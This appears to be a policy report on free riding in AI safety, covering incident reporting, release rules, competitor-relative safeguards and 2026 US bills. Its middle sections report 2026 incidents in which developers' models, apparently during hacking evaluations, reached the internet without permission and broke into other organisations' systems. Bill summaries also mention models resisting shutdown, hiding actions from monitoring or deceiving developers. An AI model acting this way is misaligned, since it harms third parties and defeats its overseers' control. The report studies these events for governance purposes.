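| Public trust in AI | Between a sum and a weakest link | Mostly no, though a certificate might help |

The first benefit is the clearest case of free riding, because developers who skip testing can enjoy almost all of it while undoing only part of it. They also benefit from repaired software, but having one more developer search for flaws may add little. With misuse, a capable untested developer undoes most of the protection for everyone, so the public danger it creates is a stronger objection than free riding.

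Blomquist and colleagues note that companies can protect a safety technique as intellectual property for a time, but that it usually spreads through the field eventually, partly because AI researchers often publish openly. A club that relies on secret methods to attract members would therefore need a steady supply of new methods.

Companies and governments may also refuse to share safety work because it can make models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues think developers can share some tools with little risk of this kind of capability gain, including test procedures, monitoring for harmful content, incident response plans, and shutdown mechanisms. Other safety work is harder to separate from capabilities. For example, a technique that makes a model more reliable also makes it a better product. Access to such techniques would be a good reason to join a club, but competing members may be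 reluctant to share them even with each other.

Blomquist and colleagues leave open how to classify a test with excludable benefits, such as one a company can patent or keep secret, when a failure it would have caught could hurt everyone. A government could require the company to license the test to its rivals for a fee. Without the fee, companies might invent fewer tests. The researchers worry that treating safety as a public good could discourage private research if companies have to share what they discover, and that it could make the leading developers seem less responsible for the dangers of their own models.

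### What evidence would settle the sorting

Most of the table is based on reasoning rather than measurement. Even the assumption that testing and repairs make models much safer needs stronger evidence. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found limited evidence on how well these work over the long term.

To learn whether accidents simply add up, researchers would need to know whether different companies' models fail in the same situations. They could put all the models through the same simulated emergencies, before and after repairs, and count how often two fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) does something similar for ordinary mistakes, testing whether models agree with each other more than with the right answers. Models that make the same errors on exam questions may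 not cause the same disasters, so tests of dangerous behaviour would be more useful. Few shared failures would support the figure of 79%, but if models often failed together, a single untested developer would undo much more than the independent example implies.

The most useful evidence on misuse would be what people do after a developer bans them or tightens its safeguards. A single company cannot follow users after they leave, but several companies could compare their records of banned accounts, or police could examine the devices of people they arrest. If most misusers give up or achieve much less elsewhere, safeguards help even when one developer has none. If they move and do as well as before, the risk depends on the developer with the weakest safeguards.

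The software case is the easiest to check. Two developers could search the same program separately and compare lists. If each finds 100 flaws and 80 appear on both lists, the second search has added only 20. If only 10 appear on both, it has added 90, and requiring several developers to search would be worth the expense.

Evidence on reputation could come from the months after a serious incident. If customers leave the company responsible for its rivals, the rivals have gained from its carelessness and have little to fear from an untested competitor. If sales instead fall across the industry, or lawmakers restrict every company, Trout is right that one company can harm the rest.

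## Incident reporting when one developer stays silent

A developer whose model breaks into another company's computers learns something its rivals need to know. They may use the same testing contractor or similar training methods, and a short warning could help them find the same fault before it causes harm. But the developer that sends the warning already knows what went wrong, so it learns nothing from reporting and gets bad headlines, nervous customers and perhaps a lawsuit that quotes its report.

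Suppose each of five developers has one such incident. Reporting it costs the developer $12 million and is worth $5 million to each of the other four, plus $15 million to the public. If all five report, each gains $20 million from the others' reports and ends up $8 million better off after the cost of its own. A developer that stays silent while the others report keeps the full $20 million. Each developer is $12 million better off staying silent, whatever the others do, so none of them reports and none learns from the others' incidents.

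The temptation to free ride is stronger with incident reporting than with testing. In the earlier example, a developer recovered $10 million of the $30 million it spent on a test. A developer that reports an incident gains at most the small benefit of working in an industry with fewer accidents.

A developer may still report an incident if it expects somebody else to reveal it. Suppose that exposure by a victim or journalist would cost the developer $40 million, because its silence would look like a cover-up. Reporting is then cheaper if the chance of exposure is above 30%. Voluntary reporting should therefore work best for incidents that other people have already noticed, where a report adds the least new information.

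### What firms share when they can choose

American companies faced the same problem with computer security in the early 2000s, when the government encouraged them to form groups to exchange warnings about attacks. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) uses a mathematical model to examine whether members of such a group would share information with each other.

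Their model has two firms. Each chooses how much to spend on security, *x*, to make the following total as small as possible:

*P*(*x*, *θ′* × *x′*) × *L* + *x*.

Here *L* is the firm's loss from a breach and *P* is the chance of one. The other firm spends *x′* and passes on a share *θ′* of what it learns, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The firm can therefore reduce its risk by spending more or by hearing more from the other firm.

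In the simplest version, a dollar that another firm spends on shared knowledge protects the receiving firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. If each firm would spend $30 million working alone, it now spends until what it spends and what others spent on the knowledge it receives total $30 million.

| Who shares half of what they learn? | Firm A spends | Firm B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 30 |
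| Both | 20 | 20 |
| Only B | 15 | 30 |

If both share, each saves 10 and is as secure as before. But A can save another 5 by staying silent, because B then has to find everything out for itself and still passes half of it on to A. If B stays silent, A spends 30 whether or not it shares, so it has no reason to share. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms will share nothing if left to choose. Their analysis leaves out embarrassment and lawsuits, which would make silence even more attractive.

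Enforced sharing lowers the two firms' total costs but does not necessarily improve their security, because each may rely on the other's work and do less of its own. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that starts receiving information cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm accepts this because it saves more on security than it loses in extra breaches. People outside the firm might not accept it, and the model includes only the two firms' costs. If the breach is an AI model attacking a hospital, a rule that made developers share reports could save them money while slightly raising the risk to patients.

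Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each firm for the other's actual losses and paying it a fixed sum in return. Each firm would then share all useful information, because it would pay for any breach its silence allowed. The scheme works in theory, but the organiser would have to measure every loss and know how much each firm's spending reduces the risk, which nobody could do for AI at present.

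### Publishing reports or keeping them for contributors

Lawmakers or an industry group must decide who may read the reports. In the example with five developers, if four report, the fifth gains the following amounts in millions of dollars.

| Choice of the fifth developer | Reports published | Reports open only to contributors |
|---|---|---|
| It reports | 8 | 8 |
| It stays silent | 20 | 0 |

Sharing the reports only among developers that contribute their own, as a club good, gives the fifth developer a reason to join, whereas publishing them lets it benefit without reporting. If it joins, the public gains $75 million from five reports, compared with $60 million from four published ones. If it stays out anyway, perhaps because it fears lawsuits more than most, each report reaches three other developers instead of four. The public's gain then falls to about $45 million, and the fifth developer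 may repeat a mistake that the others have already made.

A small club also has trouble getting started. With three members, each pays 12 and receives lessons worth 10, so all three would leave. On these figures, at least four of the five developers must join before membership is worthwhile.

### How pilots report mistakes

Aviation has a way to publish the lessons from incidents and still reward the people who report them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington in bad weather flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

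The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Few pilots used it, because they didn't trust the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) removes names and identifying details, warns of urgent hazards and publishes the rest in a database that anyone can search.

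A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA later learns of the violation another way. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. The reporting system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, many of them about mistakes that nobody else would have noticed.

Only those who send a report get the reward, so NASA can let everyone read the results. In the example with five developers, suppose that anonymity cuts the cost of a report from $12 million to $3 million and that protection from punishment is worth $4 million. A developer would then gain $1 million by reporting, whatever the others did.

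AI developers could not simply copy the aviation system. Anonymity is much harder to preserve among five companies than among hundreds of thousands of pilots, because readers could often guess which company had the accident. Protection from fines is also useful only to those who might be fined. Pilots report voluntarily in an industry with thousands of binding rules, but a developer that no law requires to test or contain its models has little to be protected from. The aviation system also takes reports mainly from individuals, whose interests differ from their employer's. An engineer at an AI company might want to report something that the company would rather keep quiet.

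Airlines must notify federal investigators immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents. The voluntary system collects reports of the smaller errors that come before them.

In 2022, Congress passed a law directing the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write rules that require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious cyberattack within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. The law shields the reports from lawsuits and public records requests, and requires CISA to share the lessons without naming the victims. CISA can also subpoena a company it suspects of failing to report. The Securities and Exchange Commission went further in 2023 by requiring listed companies to disclose a major cyberattack to investors and the public within four business days of deciding that it was material. Because the deadline runs from that decision, companies have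 a reason to delay it.

### The disclosures of 2026

Four leading AI developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. No federal law required them to tell the public.

| Developer | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told others | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Early signs in late May; link to the victim on 20 July | 21 July | The victim, on 16 July |
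| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | Victims from 27 July; public on 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Early August | Probably the press |
| Google | May | Unclear | After Meta | Probably the press |

Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models attacked, disclosed the attack first. It went to the police and the public without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and announced its part in the attack on 21 July. Hugging Face was already investigating by then, so OpenAI had good reason to expect exposure if it said nothing.

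OpenAI could have known much sooner. In late May, one of its teams noticed models reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant these signs were, which would have made it hard for the company to report them.

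The first account was also incomplete. A week later, OpenAI updated its original announcement (OpenAI, 2026) to disclose that the models had used four accounts on other services during the same incident and a few more in other evaluations. It did not disclose the warning signs from May and June until its August report. A rule requiring one complete report would have forced OpenAI to wait or guess, so a short early report with later additions seems better.

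Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence that a company will report incidents without being found out. It began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, which it says prompted the search. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for up to three months before the announcement gave it a reason to look.

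Anthropic encouraged other developers to make similar searches, but it is hard to tell whether Meta or Google did so because of that. Fortune (2026) credits The Information with breaking the story about Meta on a Thursday, which would be 6 August, and says that Meta then confirmed it. But Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta made a statement the day before, so the order is slightly uncertain. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, according to a news report quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026).

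The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all involved the same testing contractor, Irregular. Anthropic told Irregular about its three incidents on 27 July, which gave the contractor information that could have helped its other customers search their own records. This suggests that a reporting rule should cover testers as well as developers. A contractor that works for several developers may see a fault recur before any of them does. It also has reasons to stay silent, because it depends on those developers for income and may have promised them secrecy.

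Speaking up brought legal and political scrutiny. The Next Web reported that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta, calling misconfigured tests "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asking for federal disclosure obligations for frontier model evaluations. The companies may have deserved this scrutiny, but a developer watching it, with an unnoticed incident of its own, would have learned that it could avoid the same treatment by staying silent.

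Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish detailed records of what their engineers asked for and what the models did. Other developers would learn more from these records than from a summary, but the records could also expose the victims. Anthropic planned to release one lightly edited record and withheld the rest to avoid exposing victims.

### What the reporting laws require

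California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report serious incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would add a federal reporting requirement.

| Law or bill | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
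| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Makers of the most capable models on the EU market | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
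| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Companies that earned at least $500 million in a year from a system costing over $100 million in computing | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | $2 million a day |

The European code of practice makes the EU reporting deadline more precise. CSIS lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for lesser harm to people, property or the environment.

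These deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident. In California, harm from a catastrophic risk counts only above the Illinois Act's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Loss of control over a model counts if it kills or injures somebody. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's three incidents would probably not qualify, since nobody was hurt and its models do not seem to have deceived the company. OpenAI's might, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not whether models would evade OpenAI's controls.

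European law is broader, since a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to trigger the duty to report. But The Next Web notes that the duty applies only once a developer has put a model on the market, and the model that did most of the work at Hugging Face was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to sell. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part, so whether OpenAI had to report may depend on whether it was offering that model in Europe at the time. A developer could therefore avoid the duty for its most capable systems by keeping them in-house, where it may know least about how they behave.

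The penalties also differ enormously. If a report costs a developer $12 million, a purely selfish developer would not report to avoid California's $1 million fine, even if the state caught every offender. A European fine of 3% on turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million, so a 2% chance of being caught would be enough to make reporting worthwhile. Under the Kill Switch bill, if each day of silence counts as a violation, a developer that hides an incident for 100 days risks $200 million, so the chance of being caught would have to exceed 6%.

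### The exemption for structured testing

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a developer to report if a model resisted a shutdown, hid its actions from monitoring, pursued a goal that nobody had given it, or unintentionally caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. But an event counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

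The breach of Hugging Face began in such a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) therefore lists as an open question whether the bill would cover such an incident. Its sponsors can't have written the exemption with the breach in mind, because the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). When they introduced the bill ten days later, they cited the breach as an example of the danger the bill was meant to address.

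Some exemption is reasonable because testers try to make models misbehave, and a successful test often produces the conduct that the bill lists. If developers had to report every case, they would overwhelm officials with reports, and each useful test would add to their legal exposure, so a company might test less.

As written, though, the exemption lets a developer opt out on its own. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a regulator could argue that red-teaming ended when the models got out. But the draft does not define "other structured testing" or require it to stay under control, so a developer could describe almost any internal experiment that way. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) says CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers, but the draft directs CISA to update only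 the definitions of companies and technology. CISA might therefore be unable to narrow the exemption.

The bill might still have required OpenAI to report the earlier signs. By OpenAI's account, its models first found unauthorised ways to communicate and reach the internet during training, which is not obviously a structured test. If the company became aware of this in late May, the 15-day deadline would have fallen by mid-June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. If it became aware only on 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's public disclosure. A company that is slow to pass information upwards would thus get more time to report.

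Moran has a second bill with a narrower exemption. In U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), developers would have seven days to report a model that tries to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access. They could leave out only behaviour that meets all of these conditions:

- a test designed to elicit the behaviour is its sole cause;
- the model is not in production use;
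- the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in production use.

That exemption would be hard to apply to a test of hacking ability in which a model entered a stranger's network. The bill also covers near misses, where only luck or somebody else's action prevented serious harm. It gives those who report incidents protection much like that given to pilots. Courts could not use a report as evidence against the developer, and governments could not base enforcement on it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Victims could still sue using evidence they found independently.

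Neither bill does much to inform other developers. Both exempt reports from public records requests, and neither requires the government to send the industry even an anonymous summary, so the government would learn about an incident but a company with the same fault might not. Adding a rule like NASA's, under which officials publish the lesson without naming who reported it, would fix this with little downside.

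Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a revised FRONTIER Act would also expand incident reporting.

### Compulsory reporting compared with compulsory testing

The free-rider argument is stronger for reporting, because a developer keeps almost none of the benefit of its own report. Anthropic's disclosure shows that some companies will report anyway. But Anthropic was searching when such accidents were already widely discussed, and two of its rivals seem to have said nothing until reporters had the story.

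Several objections to a testing mandate also carry less weight against incident reporting. Reporting does not delay a release, so developers avoid the $200 million that a four-week delay could cost. Officials do not have to decide which tests predict danger, because the incident has already happened. They also gain little power to favour one company over another, as long as a report cannot block a product. Developers would still have to pay lawyers and investigators, and if the definition of an incident were too broad, important reports would get lost among trivial ones.

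A reporting mandate can do some good even if it leaves out one developer. Each report adds to what the other developers know, even if one company stays silent. By contrast, one capable model without safeguards can undo much of the protection against misuse. If a law bound four of the five developers in the example, each of the four would still be $3 million better off than with no reports, and the public would gain $60 million. The fifth would free ride on their reports, and reading them would probably make it safer.

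The argument from outside risk supports reporting less clearly. A report on one accident can prevent the next, but it can't help the victims of the first, and with an engineered pathogen the first accident may be the one that matters. Near-miss reports can help prevent that accident only if there are warning signs before it.

Reporting also depends on developers looking for incidents. Anthropic found its three incidents because it had kept records of its tests and was willing to search them. A developer that ran no tests and kept no records would have had nothing to report, and it would not have broken the reporting rules in either federal bill, because the deadline starts only when a company knows or has reason to believe that an incident has happened. A reporting mandate alone therefore gives a careless developer a reason to stay ignorant. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by requiring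 developers to keep records of tests and training for a fixed period and to search them whenever another company reports a similar incident.

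## Release rules when one developer is not bound

A release rule can make a company wait while an unbound rival catches up, whereas companies that obey a reporting rule lose little time if a rival does not report.

Suppose the leading developer finishes a model 45 days before its nearest rival finishes an equally capable one, and a law requires a 60-day review before release.

| Who must wait 60 days | Leader releases | Rival releases | Leader's position |
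|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 0 | Day 45 | 45 days ahead |
| Only the leader | Day 60 | Day 45 | 15 days behind |
| Both | Day 60 | Day 105 | 45 days ahead |

If a model earns $50 million a week until a rival matches it, as in the earlier example about delay, a 45-day lead is worth about $321 million. If only the leader waits 60 days, it loses all of that, and its rival earns about $107 million in the 15 days before the leader releases. If both wait 60 days, the leader still earns its $321 million, but 60 days later.

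The leader falls behind an unbound rival only if the review takes longer than its lead. With a 45-day lead, it would still release 15 days before the rival after a 30-day review.

The public gains something even when the law binds only the leader, because the law delays the first unreviewed model from day 0 to day 45, when the rival releases its own. A 100-day review may find more problems in the leader's model than a 10-day review, but the rival's model would still come out on day 45.

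### Marginal-risk clauses

On day 45, the leader might ask why it should keep expensive safeguards when customers can buy a similar model without them. Some developers had already put marginal-risk clauses in their safety policies, which let them relax their safeguards in this situation. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025) examined the 13 safety policies that developers had published by October 2025. At least six referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models.

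Anthropic and OpenAI gave the fullest explanations. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that doing so would add only a little to the risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to act. In 2023 it had reserved such a step for an "extreme emergency", to be taken only after consulting the authorities.

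OpenAI's April 2025 policy set stricter conditions. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that a rival had released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It could then relax its own if it:

- judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- announced the change publicly;
- stayed more protective than the rival;
- shared information to support its claim.

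The other four were less explicit. Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them, and that it might adjust its security if public models with similar abilities had weaker protection. Meta counted a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with tools already available, which could include rivals' models.

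These clauses can be well reasoned. A company may spend a great deal to protect its model from theft, but thieves have little reason to steal it if they can download an equally capable one for free. The European Union's code of practice appears to let developers make this comparison with open models when they choose security measures. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code allows the same for safety measures. They also note that the practice is unusual in other industries. An aviation company, for example, could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety because a competitor had killed more people.

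### Why relaxing safeguards can raise the total risk

A developer that uses such a clause has to judge how capable the rival's model is, how well the rival protects it, and what difference its own safeguards still make. Williams and colleagues think all three judgements are difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them, and it would know even less about a competitor's model. A developer can overestimate a rival's model because of the rival's publicity, or miss safeguards that outsiders cannot see. Either mistake would let it save money, so it has a reason not to check carefully.

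Relaxing safeguards can increase the total risk even when the developer has judged its rival correctly. Some harms, such as bad medical advice or encouragement of a suicidal user, depend on how many people use a model. Suppose a model without safeguards seriously harms one user in a million, and good safeguards prevent 90% of those cases. The rival has 20 million users and no safeguards, so 20 people are harmed. The developer has 100 million users and good safeguards, so 10 are harmed. If the developer drops its safeguards because its rival has none, the total number of people harmed rises from 30 to 120.

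With deliberate misuse, the result depends on whether misusers can find and use the rival's unguarded model. In the earlier example, 10% of criminal groups succeeded in breaking into a hospital's network with an unguarded model, and 1% succeeded with a guarded one. Suppose only 40 of the 100 groups know about the rival's model and can run it. On average, four of them succeed with it, and 0.6 of the other 60 succeed with the leader's guarded model. If the leader removes its safeguards, the average number of successful groups rises from 4.6 to ten. Criminals may also achieve more with two unguarded models that have different strengths than with either alone.

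The argument for relaxing safeguards is weakest for models that might escape human control. Each unguarded model adds its own risk, as in the earlier example of models that fail independently. Williams and colleagues also say that escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

Small changes can also add up. If five developers each accept a change that adds half a percentage point to the chance of a disaster, together they add about 2.5 points, even though each could truthfully call its own contribution small. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits how far it can loosen its safeguards, but the promise requires little if the rival has almost none.

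A developer that relaxes its safeguards may also be easier to sue, because its earlier precautions show that it knew about the danger. Williams and colleagues compare this with the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to make him ill. Each owner could say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable.

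### Anthropic's changed pause commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that Williams and colleagues had examined. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

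A marginal-risk clause applies when a rival is careless, but Anthropic's new condition depends on how close the rival is, so it could apply even when the rival is careful. If the leader in the example needed 60 days to finish its safeguards, it would have to decide whether its 45-day lead was significant. If it decided the lead was not significant, it would carry on. A rival with the same policy would also carry on, since it has no lead at all, even though each might be willing to pause if the other did.

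Anthropic could fairly argue that pausing alone might give the lead to a less careful company. That argument would not apply if a law made both companies wait. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), Anthropic asked for binding rules in June 2026, proposing an aviation-style testing system in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed.

### What the American proposals would require

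The table compares the current federal arrangement with the main proposals in Congress. A summary by the law firm King & Spalding, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), describes Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, and Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act. MeriTalk describes Representative Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, and Representative Trahan's office describes the FRONTIER Act in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Stan describes the Senate talks.

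| Order or proposal | Who is bound | What testers examine | Wait before release | Who can stop a release | If the tester is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | Mainly cybersecurity | None required; developers may offer up to 30 days' access | Nobody, under the order | The developer may release |
| Secure AI Act | Providers of models that perform well on seriously dangerous tasks | Security threats | 21 days | Nobody | The bill does not specify |
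| American AI Security Act | Makers of covered foundation models | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons | 30 days, plus up to 30 more | In effect, the National Security Agency (NSA) | The developer may release |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developers of models above 10²⁶ computing operations, with more duties for larger ones | The largest developers' policies, practices and safeguards | None | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | There is no deadline |
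| Senate talks | Makers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic risks | Not published | The government, subject to challenge in court | Not published |

Outsiders can't judge how well the executive order works, because the White House has kept its testing framework secret. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or reveal who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A developer deciding whether to volunteer therefore can't easily find out whether its rivals have.

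The executive order gives nobody the power to stop a release, but the government has used other powers. In June, it suspended access to Fable 5 by using export controls to bar Anthropic from giving the model to foreign nationals. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) criticises the government for using powers not designed for AI and for giving the company no due process.

Warner's bill would make developers hand over the model itself and the software needed to run it. The NSA would test the model and offer guidance, but the developer could ignore the guidance and release the model after 21 days. Gottheimer's bill would go further by generally requiring developers to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. It would also cover later versions with substantial changes.

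The FRONTIER Act would not normally require developers to delay a release. Every developer above the computing threshold would have to publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks by the day it releases the model. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate, and give it access to their records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

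The secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewing it would require a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then appeal to the courts. The bill would make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. These limits resemble those Sexton proposed for Third Way.

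The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also affects marginal-risk arguments. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore could not use this exception to dismiss a danger just because a rival's model gives out the same information. However, the main definition covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available". A developer might argue that a rival's released model has made the help public, so Congress should close that gap.

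### The prospects in Congress

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, and any not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has also received Gottheimer's bill. King & Spalding thought Warner's bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

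Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is revising the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. The original would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. According to Broadband Breakfast, the revised bill outlined on 19 November would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Lau and colleagues report that it would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not published the new text.

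The original FRONTIER Act could release some developers from duties they already have under state law. A company might have a model above the computing threshold, annual revenue of $600 million, and $900 million of AI spending over the past three years. Illinois requires such a company to write a safety framework and, from 2028, to hire an auditor. The FRONTIER Act would require neither, because it imposes those duties only on companies with at least $1 billion of AI spending. If the Act overrode the Illinois law, as its sponsors seem to intend, the company would have fewer duties than before.

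The Senate talks in September involved John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan reports that they mainly disagreed about who should run the tests. They had published no text, and their party roles will change when Democrats take control in January. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her principles for federal safety standards with continuous testing by both government and private testers. Her committee has not yet turned these principles into a bill or decided on penalties.

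### When the tester is late

A law can bind every developer and still leave models untested. Say three developers submit models on the same day to a tester that can examine only one at a time and needs 40 days for each. If the law limits the wait to 60 days, as Gottheimer's bill does, the tester finishes the first model on day 40, and the other two developers can release theirs on day 60, before the tester has finished examining them. Without a limit, the last developer would wait until day 120.

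OpenAI proposed a similar arrangement in June 2026. Its plan would require a government test before release, but the testers could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the testers missed the deadline. Khan, who analysed the plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that such a rule would bind developers only to the extent that the testers could keep up.

A deadline protects developers from an understaffed or hostile agency, which could otherwise block a model by never finishing its review. It also lets the leading developer work out in advance whether an unbound rival could overtake it. But a developer could use up the time by handing over documents slowly. Lawmakers could prevent this by starting the 60 days only when the tester has everything it needs. They could also allow a longer review when early results suggest serious danger, so that the most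 worrying models would not be released untested just because the tester was busy.

### Whether the fines are large enough

A bound developer can choose to pay the fine and act like an unbound one. After a seven-day warning, Warner's bill would fine a company at least $100,000 for each day that a model was on sale without the required testing. In the example, a model earns $50 million a week, so releasing it 21 days early would bring in another $150 million, while the minimum fine would be $2.1 million. Even if the company never submitted the model, the minimum fine for 26 weeks would be about $18 million, compared with earnings of $1.3 billion. A company might reasonably gamble that a court wouldn't use its power to impose more than the minimum.

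A bill in the US Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would ban developers of advanced models from releasing them unless they took part in a federal testing programme, and would fine offenders at least $1 million a day. That minimum fine comes to $7 million a week, only 14% of what the model in the example earns, though Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the fine as enough to hurt even the largest companies.

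The FRONTIER Act would fine a developer up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order. For a single violation, that is up to $70 million a week, which is more than the model earns. Deliberate defiance would also be a crime.

### Developers that the rules would miss

A foreign company that publishes its model on a website abroad may have nothing to lose by breaking American law, unlike one that sells to American customers. Gottheimer's separate bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would ban Chinese models with published weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on those models. This would protect government computers and deprive Chinese developers of some customers, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model at home.

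The US government can regulate an American developer's open-weight model before release but has little control over it afterwards. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would cover open-weight releases, and Cantwell wants her standards to cover them too. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing the weights of a model already on sale would count as a substantial change, so the developer would need to publish a new report. But an emergency order would come too late once thousands of people had copies of the weights. For open-weight models, a test before release is therefore much more useful than a power to intervene later.

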